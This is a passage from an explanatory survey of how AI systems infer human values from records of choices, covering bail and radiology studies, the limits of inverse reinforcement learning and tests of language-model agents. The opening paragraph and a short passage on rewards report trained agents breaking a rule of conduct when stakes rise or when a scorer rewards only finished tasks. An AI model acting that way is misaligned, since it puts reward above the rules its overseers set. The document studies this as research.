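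The same paper tests small neural networks on task stakes up to twice as high as any in training. Networks trained to repeat their own rewarded actions had always followed the rule in training at R = 2.5. At the doubled stakes they broke it 69% or 83% of the time, depending on whether they had kept training on old cases. Networks trained to predict which action the humans would reward broke it only 8% or 9% of the time. When one of these was given an extra input marking the situations where the rule was absolute, it broke the rule 43% of the time instead of 8%. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but the results suggest a useful test of whether behaviour changes when the reward for breaking a rule rises while the rule and its importance stay the same.

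### Why match the frequencies?

The learned policy ends up taking each action as often as the environment rewards it. Brennan and colleagues justify this with a model of selection in which many copies of an agent all face the same situation in every generation. The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%. Each copy that takes the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the rest leave none.

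If a share f of the copies takes the task action, the population is multiplied by mf in a task generation and by m(1 - f) in a conduct generation. Its average logarithmic growth is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 - f).

The slope of this expression is 0.8/f - 0.2/(1 - f), which is zero at f = 0.8. Suppose that m is 2 and that eight of ten generations reward the task. Over those ten generations, a population that splits 80/20 grows 6.9-fold, one that splits 90/10 grows 4.4-fold, and one that splits evenly ends at its original size. If every copy takes the task action, the population dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct.

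Matching is the worse strategy for a single copy. A copy that matches takes the task action 80% of the time and is right on 80% of those occasions, which contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It takes the conduct action the other 20% of the time and is right on 20% of those occasions, which adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It therefore earns a reward 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always takes the task action. But matching protects the population from a generation in which every copy makes the same mistake.

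The result depends on this form of selection. If the rewarded action varied independently from copy to copy, always taking the task action would be best for the population too. If all copies shared the same rewarded action in only half the generations, the best share would be about 88%. If copies that wrongly took the task action kept a tenth of their offspring, it would be about 89%.

Suppose a company trains a system on an inspector's log that shows supervisor approval for 80% of batches of a certain kind, with no recorded reason why the rest were held. A system that releases such batches at random 80% of the time will agree with the log 68% of the time, while one that always releases them will agree 80% of the time. Releasing at random would also treat identical batches differently. The 80% might come from one supervisor who wavers, or from five who disagree, four always releasing and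 one always holding. Both produce the same approval rate, and copying it doesn't show who is right.

The agent also learns whatever its environment rewards, including bad conduct. Suppose it meets a situation 100 times while humans reward only the action that follows a rule of conduct, and then moves to a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks. It is more likely than not to break the rule within the next 12 encounters, and after 100 it breaks the rule half the time. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that what an environment rewards may not be what people ought to value.

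### Values without a common scale

All four forms of judgment assume that the decision-maker can rank the options. She may be unable to if some of her values are incommensurable. Tan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a way to recognize when people have no common scale for two options. Suppose a council has enough money to restore a chapel or save a wood, but not both, and its members think neither project is better. A donor then offers an extra 1,000 euros for the chapel. If the projects had been exactly equal, the donation would make the chapel the better choice. If the members still think neither is better, the projects weren't equal, and the members have no common scale for them.

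The council still has to choose, and an AI system that advises it has to recommend something. This is a good reason to have some procedure for choosing, but it doesn't show that the council had an exchange rate between buildings and woods. If the council restores the chapel, an analyst can find weights that explain the decision. Those weights describe one choice, and the members aren't committed to them when they next compare a building with a wood.

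Tan and colleagues suggest models that can leave some options unranked, for example by giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. Such a range differs from the earlier estimate that L lies between 200,000 and 500,000 euros, which was wide because the log had only two entries. If the inspector has no exact figure for an injury, more decisions won't reveal one. It is hard to tell from a log of noisy choices whether she has one, because even if she did, a small improvement to one option would barely change how often she chose it.

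For this reason, Tan and colleagues would limit systems that learn a single reward function to narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. An inspector may compare scrapped goods with late deliveries in euros but refuse to put a price on an injury to a customer's hand.

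## What outcomes add to a record of choices

An inspector who won't put a price on an injury still has to estimate how likely one is. To decide on a batch by its consequences, she has to estimate how likely it is to be faulty and judge how bad a fault would be. Her decision combines the two, so an analyst who sees only the decision can't tell how much each contributed.

The estimates so far assume that her forecast is the p in the log. Suppose instead she believes every risk is double the true figure. When she holds a batch at p = 5%, she thinks the risk is 10%, so L must be at least 100,000 euros. When she releases one at p = 2%, she thinks the risk is 4%, so L can be at most 250,000. The two decisions that implied a loss between 200,000 and 500,000 euros now imply one between 100,000 and 250,000. If she multiplies every risk by some number k, her choices depend only on k × L, so a longer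 log of the same kind can't separate k from L.

This matters once a system has better forecasts than she does. Suppose a long log shows that she starts holding batches at about 3.3%. If her forecasts are accurate, L is 300,000 euros, but if she thinks every risk is twice what it is, L is only 150,000. In the second case, releasing a batch with a real risk of 5% would have an expected cost of 7,500 euros by her own valuation, which is less than the cost of a delay. She would release it if she knew the real risk, but a system that copied her decisions would still hold it.

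Some logs don't even record p. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revealed Information* that if an analyst knows only how often someone takes each action, any frequencies fit some combination of beliefs and values. The analyst can always suppose that the person considers the options equally good, which would explain any mixture.

Knowing the valuation changes this. Suppose L is 300,000 euros and the inspector holds 30% of all batches. She holds a batch only if she thinks its risk is at least 3.3%, so her estimates must average at least 1% across all batches, even if she thinks the rest carry no risk. If only 0.5% of batches are faulty, she is overestimating the risk. But to learn that figure, the factory would need to know whether the held batches were faulty, as well as the released ones.

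### What the factory can learn from released batches

Suppose the factory follows up every batch she releases. Of 1,000 batches released at a reading of 2%, 20 turn out to be faulty, so the gauge was about right for those batches. The factory would learn less from 100 batches, because a true fault rate of 2% would produce no faults about 13% of the time. A single faulty batch doesn't show that she was wrong to release it, although people often judge decisions by their results.

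The 20 faults also don't show what she believed. She might have thought the risk was 2% or 4%, and with a suitable L she would have released the batches either way. To find out, someone would have to ask her for an estimate before each decision and record it.

The follow-up also provides no direct information about the batches she held, because the factory reworks them. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A firm never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a hospital may not learn whether a patient had a heart attack if the doctor doesn't order a test.

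Selective labels can mislead a system badly if the decision-maker sees something that the log leaves out. Suppose 200 batches have a reading of 4%, and half of them have a scuffed seal, which the log doesn't record. The fault rate is 7% for batches with scuffed seals and 1% for the others. The inspector holds the scuffed batches and releases the other 100, and about one of those turns out to be faulty.

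A system trained on these outcomes would estimate a 1% risk for batches with a reading of 4%, and would release all 200. About seven of the 100 additional batches would be faulty. With L at 300,000 euros, that is a loss of 2.1 million euros to save 1 million in delays. More data wouldn't correct this error as long as the inspector kept checking the seals.

Real records have gaps like this. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports gaps that researchers found by reading judges' justifications for bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. The database left out crimes in other counties, and some forms contained errors. Judges also relied on details missing from the structured data, such as how violent an alleged assault had been. Two cases that looked alike in the data could therefore have looked quite different to the judge.

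### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

The factory could solve its problem by testing each held batch before reworking it. Courts can't do the same, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial. However, if cases go to decision-makers at random, researchers can learn something about the missing outcomes by comparing lenient decision-makers with strict ones.

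Suppose two inspectors each receive 1,000 batches at random. The strict one releases 700, of which 7 are faulty, and holds 300. Her records alone don't show how many of the held batches are faulty, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 300. The lenient one releases 900, of which 27 are faulty, and holds 100, so between 27 and 127 of her 1,000 batches are faulty.

Because the batches were assigned at random, the strict inspector's 1,000 should contain about the same number of faults. Subtracting the 7 among her releases leaves between 20 and 120 among the 300 she held, or 6.7% to 40% of them. This range is still wide, but it rules out the possibility that every batch she held was good.

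An analyst who wants a single figure has to assume more. For example, she could assume that the lenient inspector released everything the strict one would have released, plus 200 others. Those 200 batches would then account for the 20 additional faults, a rate of 10%. But the assumption fails if the inspectors look for different things, and it still gives no fault rate for the 100 batches that even the lenient inspector held. Bounds don't require the inspectors to agree about which batches are worse.

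### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known study to use such comparisons is about bail in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, and asked whether its predictions would have led to better decisions.

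The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released. The algorithm then chose some of them to jail, until it reached the jailing rate of stricter judges. The researchers knew what the rest went on to do, because the lenient judges had released them all. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, the researchers simulated outcomes under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen, as *Man and machine* (2026) explains in a review of AI in judicial decisions.

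In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These differences are large, but they were not measured in courts that used the algorithm.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that judges may have aims that the algorithm's target leaves out, a problem they call omitted-payoff bias. A judge might care most about violent crime or racial inequality, and an algorithm that reduced total crime could still do worse by her standards. The researchers checked some of these aims and found that the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

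Researchers could only check aims for which they had data. If a judge released someone so that he could keep his job, researchers using crime figures would count any crime he committed against her decision but would not count the job in its favor. New York bail decisions are unusually well suited to this kind of comparison because the law limits what judges may consider. *Man and machine* notes that decisions to release or jail people often involve considerations other than the risk of reoffending.

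### When can we say that a judge predicts badly?

If an algorithm and a judge disagree, the judge may be worse at predicting, may have different values, or may know something the algorithm doesn't. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, sets out when researchers can identify a systematic prediction mistake.

An earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022), explains why proving that someone predicts badly requires assumptions about both her values and the missing outcomes. Suppose the inspector releases glue at a reading of 5% but holds paint at 2%. If her values can depend on the product, she may think faulty paint does more harm than faulty glue. Even if they can't, every batch of paint she held might have been faulty, and she might have seen some sign of this that the log left out. A researcher who allows every recorded characteristic to affect her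 values, or allows the missing outcomes to take any value, generally can't prove that she predicts badly.

The researcher therefore has to assume that some characteristics affect only the forecast, and put limits on the missing outcomes. For example, suppose batches have red or blue labels depending on which machine filled them, and the colour makes no difference to how bad a fault would be. Of the red batches the inspector released, 6% were faulty. A comparison with a lenient colleague shows that at most 4% of the blue batches the inspector held were faulty.

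If she forecasts accurately, no value of L can explain her choices. Releasing the red batches makes sense only if 0.06 × L is at most 10,000 euros, so L is at most about 167,000 euros. Holding the blue ones makes sense only if 0.04 × L is at least 10,000 euros, so L is at least 250,000 euros. She could have had fewer faults with no more delays by holding some of the red batches and releasing the same number of blue ones. Private information can't explain her choices either, because if she had used it well, the batches she held would have been riskier than the ones she released.

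Rambachan looked for such misrankings among the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 in total. Courts assigned judges to shifts by rotation, so he could use the more lenient judges' cases to put bounds on how often jailed defendants would have failed to appear in court. He predicted each defendant's risk from outcomes in other judges' cases and sorted defendants into ten risk groups. He then compared released defendants in the riskier groups with jailed defendants in the safer ones.

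He repeated the test under different assumptions about what could affect a judge's valuation:

| Characteristics allowed to affect the judge's valuation | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once. Without it, about half of the judges failed. Even at the lowest figure, five of the 25 judges made decisions that no preference about defendants' race or age group could explain if their forecasts were accurate. Giving judges more freedom would normally make the test easier to pass, but the figure rose when Rambachan allowed for felony charges, possibly because he also redrew the risk groups each time.

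The judges made most of their mistakes on defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Their decisions implied that they considered these two groups more alike than they were. In Rambachan's simulations, when an algorithm took over only these decisions, the worst-case result was never worse than the judges' own and was up to 20% better. Replacing the judges entirely could make it up to 25% worse, depending on how he weighted jailing people against missed court dates. A system may therefore do better by correcting a judge only where the evidence shows that she is wrong.

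The test can't detect every kind of mistake. An inspector who thinks every risk is twice what it is still ranks batches in the right order, so she would pass, and the analyst would still overestimate L.

The assumption about which characteristics affect only the forecast also has to come from outside the record. Rambachan suggests following earlier studies, relying on legal or social rules about what ought to matter, or reporting how the results change under different assumptions. The next section covers a more general proof that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate mistakes from values.

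### Radiologists who miss more and diagnose more

Differences in skill can also look like differences in values. Suppose two inspectors each receive 100 batches, of which 10 are faulty. The first holds 14 batches and catches 9 of the faulty ones, while the second holds 30 and catches only 7. The second inspector appears to worry more about faults because she holds more batches. But if she were as skilled as the first and only more cautious, she should have missed fewer faults, and she missed three while the first missed one.

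Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to radiologists who look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Patients reached radiologists roughly at random, so each radiologist should have seen a similar share of patients with pneumonia. Outcomes were again incomplete. A patient whom a radiologist cleared might return with pneumonia, which would reveal a missed case, but it was much harder to discover that a treated patient had never needed treatment.

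Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer. According to a summary by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, the study covered more than 4 million potential cases, and differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

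Skill can affect decisions even among people with the same values. If a missed pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, a radiologist who finds X-rays hard to read has good reason to diagnose pneumonia in more patients. A system that assumed everyone was equally skilled would mistake this for a stronger dislike of missed cases. It would then give missed cases too much weight when acting on its own forecasts, which might be much more accurate, and diagnose too many people.

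Chan and colleagues say that skill and preferences "may be partially identified", meaning that the data can narrow the possibilities for both without necessarily determining either exactly. Their method also needs many decision-makers with comparable cases, so a factory with one inspector and no follow-up couldn't use it.

### Learning from what would have happened

These methods use outcomes to check forecasts, while others use estimates of outcomes to infer what the decision-maker values. In 2021, Ioana Bica and colleagues combined inverse reinforcement learning with estimates of what would have followed from each option, including the ones the expert turned down.

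Take a doctor deciding whether to give a patient antibiotics. Their approach first estimates from past records how the patient would do with and without the drug. It then gives each option a score, which is a weighted sum of its expected outcomes:

score of action a = w₁ × E(Y₁ | history, a) + w₂ × E(Y₂ | history, a).

Here Y₁ might be the patient's fever, Y₂ might be a side effect, and E is the expected value given the patient's history and the action. The algorithm looks for the weights w₁ and w₂ that best explain the doctor's choices over time. If she often accepts a likely side effect to bring down a slight fever, the weight on fever must be relatively large.

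The inspector's possible outcomes are a delay if she holds a batch and a fault if she releases it. An analyst could estimate the risk of a fault from earlier batches with similar histories and use that estimate in place of the gauge's p. The ratio of the two weights would then show how many delays she considers as bad as one fault.

The difficult part is estimating the outcomes of options the expert didn't choose. Doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a simple average can make a helpful drug look harmful. Bica and colleagues adjusted for this using each patient's recorded history, which works only if the history includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. The adjustment would fail for the batches with scuffed seals, and for Harris County judges who relied on details missing from the database.

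Even perfect estimates wouldn't remove the original ambiguity, because the expert's choices depend on what she expected, which may differ from what the estimates show she should have expected.

### Do language-model agents use outcomes?

A system can learn from recorded outcomes only if they affect its decisions. Many AI agents now keep a history of what they have tried and how well it worked. An agent that repeats an action that scored well may be responding to the score, but it may also favour the action's name or its place in the list.

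To tell these apart, *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) edited such histories and asked the agent to choose again. One edit reassigned the scores, so that a good score now belonged to a different action. Another moved each action, along with its score, to a new place in the history. A third renamed the actions in both the history and the menu. An agent that relies on outcomes should change its choices when the scores are reassigned and ignore the other two edits.

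Researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, on choices between four ways of selecting data. A small statistical model would learn from the selected data to recognize malignant tumours or good wines, and its performance was the score. Each history contained 24 earlier choices with their scores. The researchers used 48 sets of histories and made every request twice to subtract changes caused by random variation in Astra's answers.

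Reassigning the scores changed about 81% of Astra's choices. Moving actions together with their scores changed none of its choices, and neither did renaming the actions. In both the original and the edited histories, Astra always chose the action with the highest average score. Choosing the action with the single best score would have matched its choices less than half the time.

Other models also responded to outcomes, though less consistently. Reassigning the scores changed between 12% and 33% of choices for three versions of GPT-5.6, while reordering the intact records changed less than 2%. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 25% and 15%, so its choices also depended on the order of the records. The tests differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

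An ordinary accuracy test can miss such differences. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of small programs to choose the action with the highest total score. The two programs in each pair made identical choices on the original test histories. When the researchers rearranged the records without changing any scores, one program in each pair made the same choices as before, while the other changed between 54% and 80% of its choices. The researchers also built programs that counted how often each action appeared and ignored the scores. A system trained on the inspector's log might similarly copy whatever she did most often and learn nothing from the faults that followed.

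An agent that relies on recorded outcomes is vulnerable to errors in them. In another experiment, Astra started with the results of eight trials, ran three more of its own and then submitted one of 96 possible designs for a prediction system. With the correct history, its submissions scored 0.618 on average in a final test. When the scores in the history were reassigned, its submissions averaged 0.359, even though the results of its three new trials were genuine. A simple procedure that tried three designs at random and submitted the best one on record scored 0.443 with the same false history and 0.610 with the correct one, only slightly below Astra.

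Astra recovered better when fixing software bugs. Over 24 tasks, false scores in the history changed its first choice of fix 60% of the time but its final choice only 17%. Its average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

These experiments show that current agents can use recorded outcomes, but the agents' histories were much simpler than most decision records. They contained scored trials instead of human decisions, and a higher score was always better. In the inspector's log, the outcome is whether a fault occurred, and someone still has to decide how many delays are acceptable to prevent one fault.

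Averaging past scores is also a poor rule when the decision-maker's choices determined which outcomes anyone can see. In the example of the scuffed seals, averaging would put the risk of releasing a batch at 1% and lead an agent to release dangerous batches. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether Astra would detect that the held batches were missing.

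## Telling mistakes apart from values

A system meant to act on the inspector's priorities has to tell her mistakes apart from her values. It should correct her if she misjudges a risk, but not if she minds faults less than her employer does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of behaviour, however long, is enough by itself to tell mistakes apart from values. Part of their argument is a proof and part is a conjecture.

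### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a decision-maker into two parts. Her reward function, R, scores every action in every situation by how much she wants it. Her planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her skill, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which gives what she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π.

An observer can see only the policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's job as easy as possible by supposing that he already knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Watching her for longer would then add nothing, but he would still have to work out which planner and which reward produced the policy.

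Their argument has three premises:

- Behaviour comes from a planner and a reward together, and the observer sees only the behaviour.
- Observation alone doesn't limit which planners she might have.
- A preference for simple explanations doesn't pick out the right pair.

If all three hold, the observer needs a further assumption about what she wants or how she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption.

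Any reward fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward. Suppose someone claims that the inspector wants the factory to burn down. Her planner could be "hold at 5% and release at 2%, whatever you want", and that reward and planner together would predict her log perfectly.

The section on estimating trade-offs assumed a competent expert, so the ambiguity there was milder, and observing her in new environments could reduce it. That doesn't help here, because the planner can be just as strange in new environments.

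### Five explanations of one log

The inspector held a batch at p = 5% and released one at p = 2%. All five explanations below fit.

| What she wants | How she decides | What a system that served those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid faults and delays, with a fault as bad as 30 delays | Picks the best option | Hold at 5%, release at 2% |
| To cause faults and delays, with a fault as good as 30 delays | Picks the worst option | Release at 5%, hold at 2% |
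| Nothing | Acts from habit, whatever she wants | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | Picks the option with the highest immediate score | Copy her, mistakes included |
| To do anything except what she does | Picks the option with the lowest immediate score | The opposite of what she does |

The second row reverses both signs in the first. An inspector who wants faults would value releasing the 5% batch at 15,000 euros and holding it at 10,000. She always picks the option that is worse by her own standard, so she holds the batch. At 2%, releasing is worth 6,000 euros to her and holding 10,000, so she releases.

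Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three explanations degenerate. One combines an indifferent planner, which acts the same way whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a greedy planner, which considers only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what she did and 0 for anything else. The explanation in the last row combines a planner that minimizes the immediate reward with a reward of -1 for doing what she did and 0 for anything else.

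A system can't solve this problem by preparing for the worst case, as Lazzati and Metelli propose for milder ambiguity. Suppose it considers only the first two rows. If it holds the 5% batch, it loses 5,000 euros by the standard of an inspector who wants faults, and if it releases the batch, it loses 5,000 euros by the standard of one who doesn't. Tossing a coin to decide reduces the expected loss to 2,500 euros under either standard, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if every reward is possible, any policy will, under some reward, lose at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

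### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. The same test might rule out the explanation that the inspector wants faults. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward.

A program can generate her behaviour from any pair that fits it by running the planner on the reward. This takes only one short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than her behaviour. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they are barely more complicated than her behaviour. For example, a program for the indifferent planner needs only a description of what she does and an instruction to ignore what she wants.

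Even if the shortest description of her decisions is "hold when the expected loss from a fault exceeds the cost of a delay", the degenerate pairs can also include that rule, as a description of her habits instead of her wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is more complicated. It has to specify her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price she would pay, and why it affects chocolate more than wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, within cultures as well as between them, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't settle that question. These reasons make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it.

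The case of reversed signs holds whether or not the conjecture is true. The correct pair and its opposite differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple. Even if the correct pair were the simplest of all, the pair in which the inspector wants faults would be only slightly more complex.

### Testing the premises

The simplicity argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character program and every competing pair has a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their result to languages in which a few basic steps, such as reversing two signs, need only short programs. Most ordinary languages meet this condition. A critic could choose a different language, but would need a reason other than making the correct pair simplest.

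Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that explains half of her decisions by habit and the other half by a reward for doing what she did.

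A stronger objection is that we already know a lot about human psychology. A person who always chose what she least wanted would be unlikely to survive long enough to become an inspector. But this reasoning depends on people wanting roughly what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals differ from what evolution selects for.

Psychological findings often include a judgment about what people value. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Psychologists call this a bias because they assume the digits don't affect what the goods are worth to the buyer. That assumption is sensible, but it didn't come from watching what people paid.

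Psychology still rules out the wildest explanations of the inspector's decisions, such as that she secretly wants faults, but it helps less in choosing between ordinary ones. If she releases more batches on Friday afternoons, she may be tired, or she may accept a little more risk to get home on time.

Looking beyond her decisions might also help. We could ask her what she wants, but speaking is an action too, and an inspector who liked faults but always chose the worst option for her own goals would tell us that she hated them. We could instead examine how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She would make the same call if she wanted his money and thought her cards would win, or if she wanted to flatter him by losing and thought from his confidence that his cards were better.

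If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. That would settle the question, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents it. Human brains don't have such labels, so a researcher has to decide what each signal represents.

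In practice we could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we would learn what she wants this way, but only because we already make many assumptions about how people behave.

The argument therefore shows that observation and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to identify people's values, but it doesn't show that those values are unknowable. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn purely from observation.

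### Where normative assumptions come from

Several methods in earlier sections rely on normative assumptions. The logit model assumes that the inspector's errors are random deviations from her true preference. Rambachan's test assumes that some characteristics affect only the forecast. An analyst can't confirm either assumption with a longer log unless they make further assumptions.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give more everyday examples of such assumptions. One is that a red-faced person shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes when the two conflict. The two researchers think a complete list would be too complicated to write by hand, and expect developers to try some assumptions and revise them after seeing what the system does.

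Philosophers have proposed a more general assumption, the principle of charity. Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs and desires unless we assume that she is mostly rational. This rules out the possibility that an inspector always does the opposite of what she wants, but it isn't enough to identify which of her decisions are mistakes.

### What people keep after reconsidering

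A developer could let the inspector decide which of her past choices were mistakes. If she sees the consequences of an old choice and wants to change it, the choice was a mistake by her own standard.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this idea with 110 people, mostly students. They studied six rules that economists often treat as requirements of rational choice. Transitivity, for example, says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants first decided whether to have a choice made by the rule or make it themselves. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

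On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule, and about 10% accepted its opposite. But those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes, which assumes that people's revised choices are better evidence of what they want than their original ones. They defend this assumption by arguing that people had more information when they revised. But more than a third of the conflicts remained after revision, and it is hard to tell what those participants wanted.

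The result is also weaker than the average suggests. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. People might change an answer simply because someone has pointed out a conflict, so they tested whether people changed their choices to fit a rule more often than to fit its opposite. They found clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an option nobody chose shouldn't change the choice among the rest. Their new experiment on the second rule, with 451 people, confirmed the original findings but with smaller effects.

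A rule called independence did worse. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery ticket to another, you should also prefer a coin toss for the first ticket to a coin toss for the second. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study, people changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit this rule and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a choice that someone keeps after reconsidering it may be a considered preference or a mistake they still can't see.

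According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments since 2010 have tested whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. The order of questions and the arguments people hear can also change their judgments, so a developer has to decide which revised judgments to treat as reflecting people's values.

### Russell and Christiano

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is among the best-known defenders of learning preferences from behaviour. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn about it mainly from human behaviour. He doesn't assume that people act rationally. Some of the Go champion Lee Sedol's moves against the program AlphaGo guaranteed his defeat, but Russell points out that this doesn't mean he wanted to lose. A machine has to take into account how hard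 Go is for a human.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this last step is the hard part. In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines an observer with unlimited computing power who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Even then, he argues, we don't know how to work out what she wants, because that requires a model of her mistakes. Finding the model that best predicts her behaviour doesn't help, because a perfect model would predict her mistakes too. A system meant to make better decisions than she does has to separate her mistakes from what she wants.

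These views conflict less than they may seem to. Russell is right that behaviour is evidence, since nearly any reasonable assumption about Lee's planner implies that he wanted to win. But everyone who watches a Go match already knows the aim of the game, whereas nobody has told the system how bad the inspector thinks an injury is. It has to infer both her aim and her errors from the same decisions. Christiano's worry is therefore more serious in cases like hers.

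### How much a wrong model matters

Every model of human error is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares common models on this point. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no deviation from that assumption, while the noisily rational model (the logit model of earlier sections) tolerates many kinds of deviation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains that the noisily rational model leads to the right behaviour if people take the best action more often than any other, even if their mistakes don't follow the assumed formula.

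This condition fails when errors tend in one direction. For example, the inspector might think every risk is twice what it is. When a batch's risk is between half the proper cutoff and the full cutoff, she would then usually choose the option that is worse by her own values, and an analyst who assumes her errors are random would infer twice her real L.

In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how far behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. They found that very mild differences can cause very large errors. Hong and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarize that result, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce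 almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

These results describe the worst case. Hong and colleagues also identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. A developer would need to know whether those conditions hold for the people in the record.

Gorman and Armstrong used a simulation to illustrate what can happen when a system treats everything people do as something they want. A recommender chose one of 1,000 videos each day for a simulated user. Five features of each video matched the user's preferences to some degree, and five, such as cliffhangers, exploited weaknesses. When a system that knew the user fully picked the video she was most likely to finish, she finished about 77% of the time but ended up worse off, averaging about -2.4 on a scale where doing something else scored zero. When a system picked the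 video she would most enjoy, she finished only about 46% of the time but averaged about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the simulation's formulas themselves, so the figures aren't estimates for real viewers.

### When mistakes are informative

A good model of someone's mistakes can help identify their goals as well as prevent errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour does.

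For example, suppose every batch in the log has a reading of 1%. An accurate inspector would release them all whether L was 100,000 or 300,000 euros, so we couldn't tell from her log which value was right. Now suppose we know that the inspector instead overestimates every risk fivefold, so she treats 1% as 5%. If L was 100,000 euros, she would expect to lose 5,000 on each batch and release them. If L was 300,000, she would expect to lose 15,000 on each and hold them. Her bias makes her decisions depend on L in cases where an accurate inspector's wouldn't.

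Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. In 20 small artificial environments, an observer tried to identify the person's reward from 64 possibilities. With enough data, the observer learned more from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones if it knew the kind and strength of their irrationality. This was true at some strength for every kind except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

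When the observer wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was better than assuming random noise. These findings support Russell's hope that behaviour contains a lot of usable evidence, and Christiano's view that using this evidence depends on how the observer models error. But real people have many biases at once, and nobody can give an observer the correct list of them.

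### Beginners and imperfect experts

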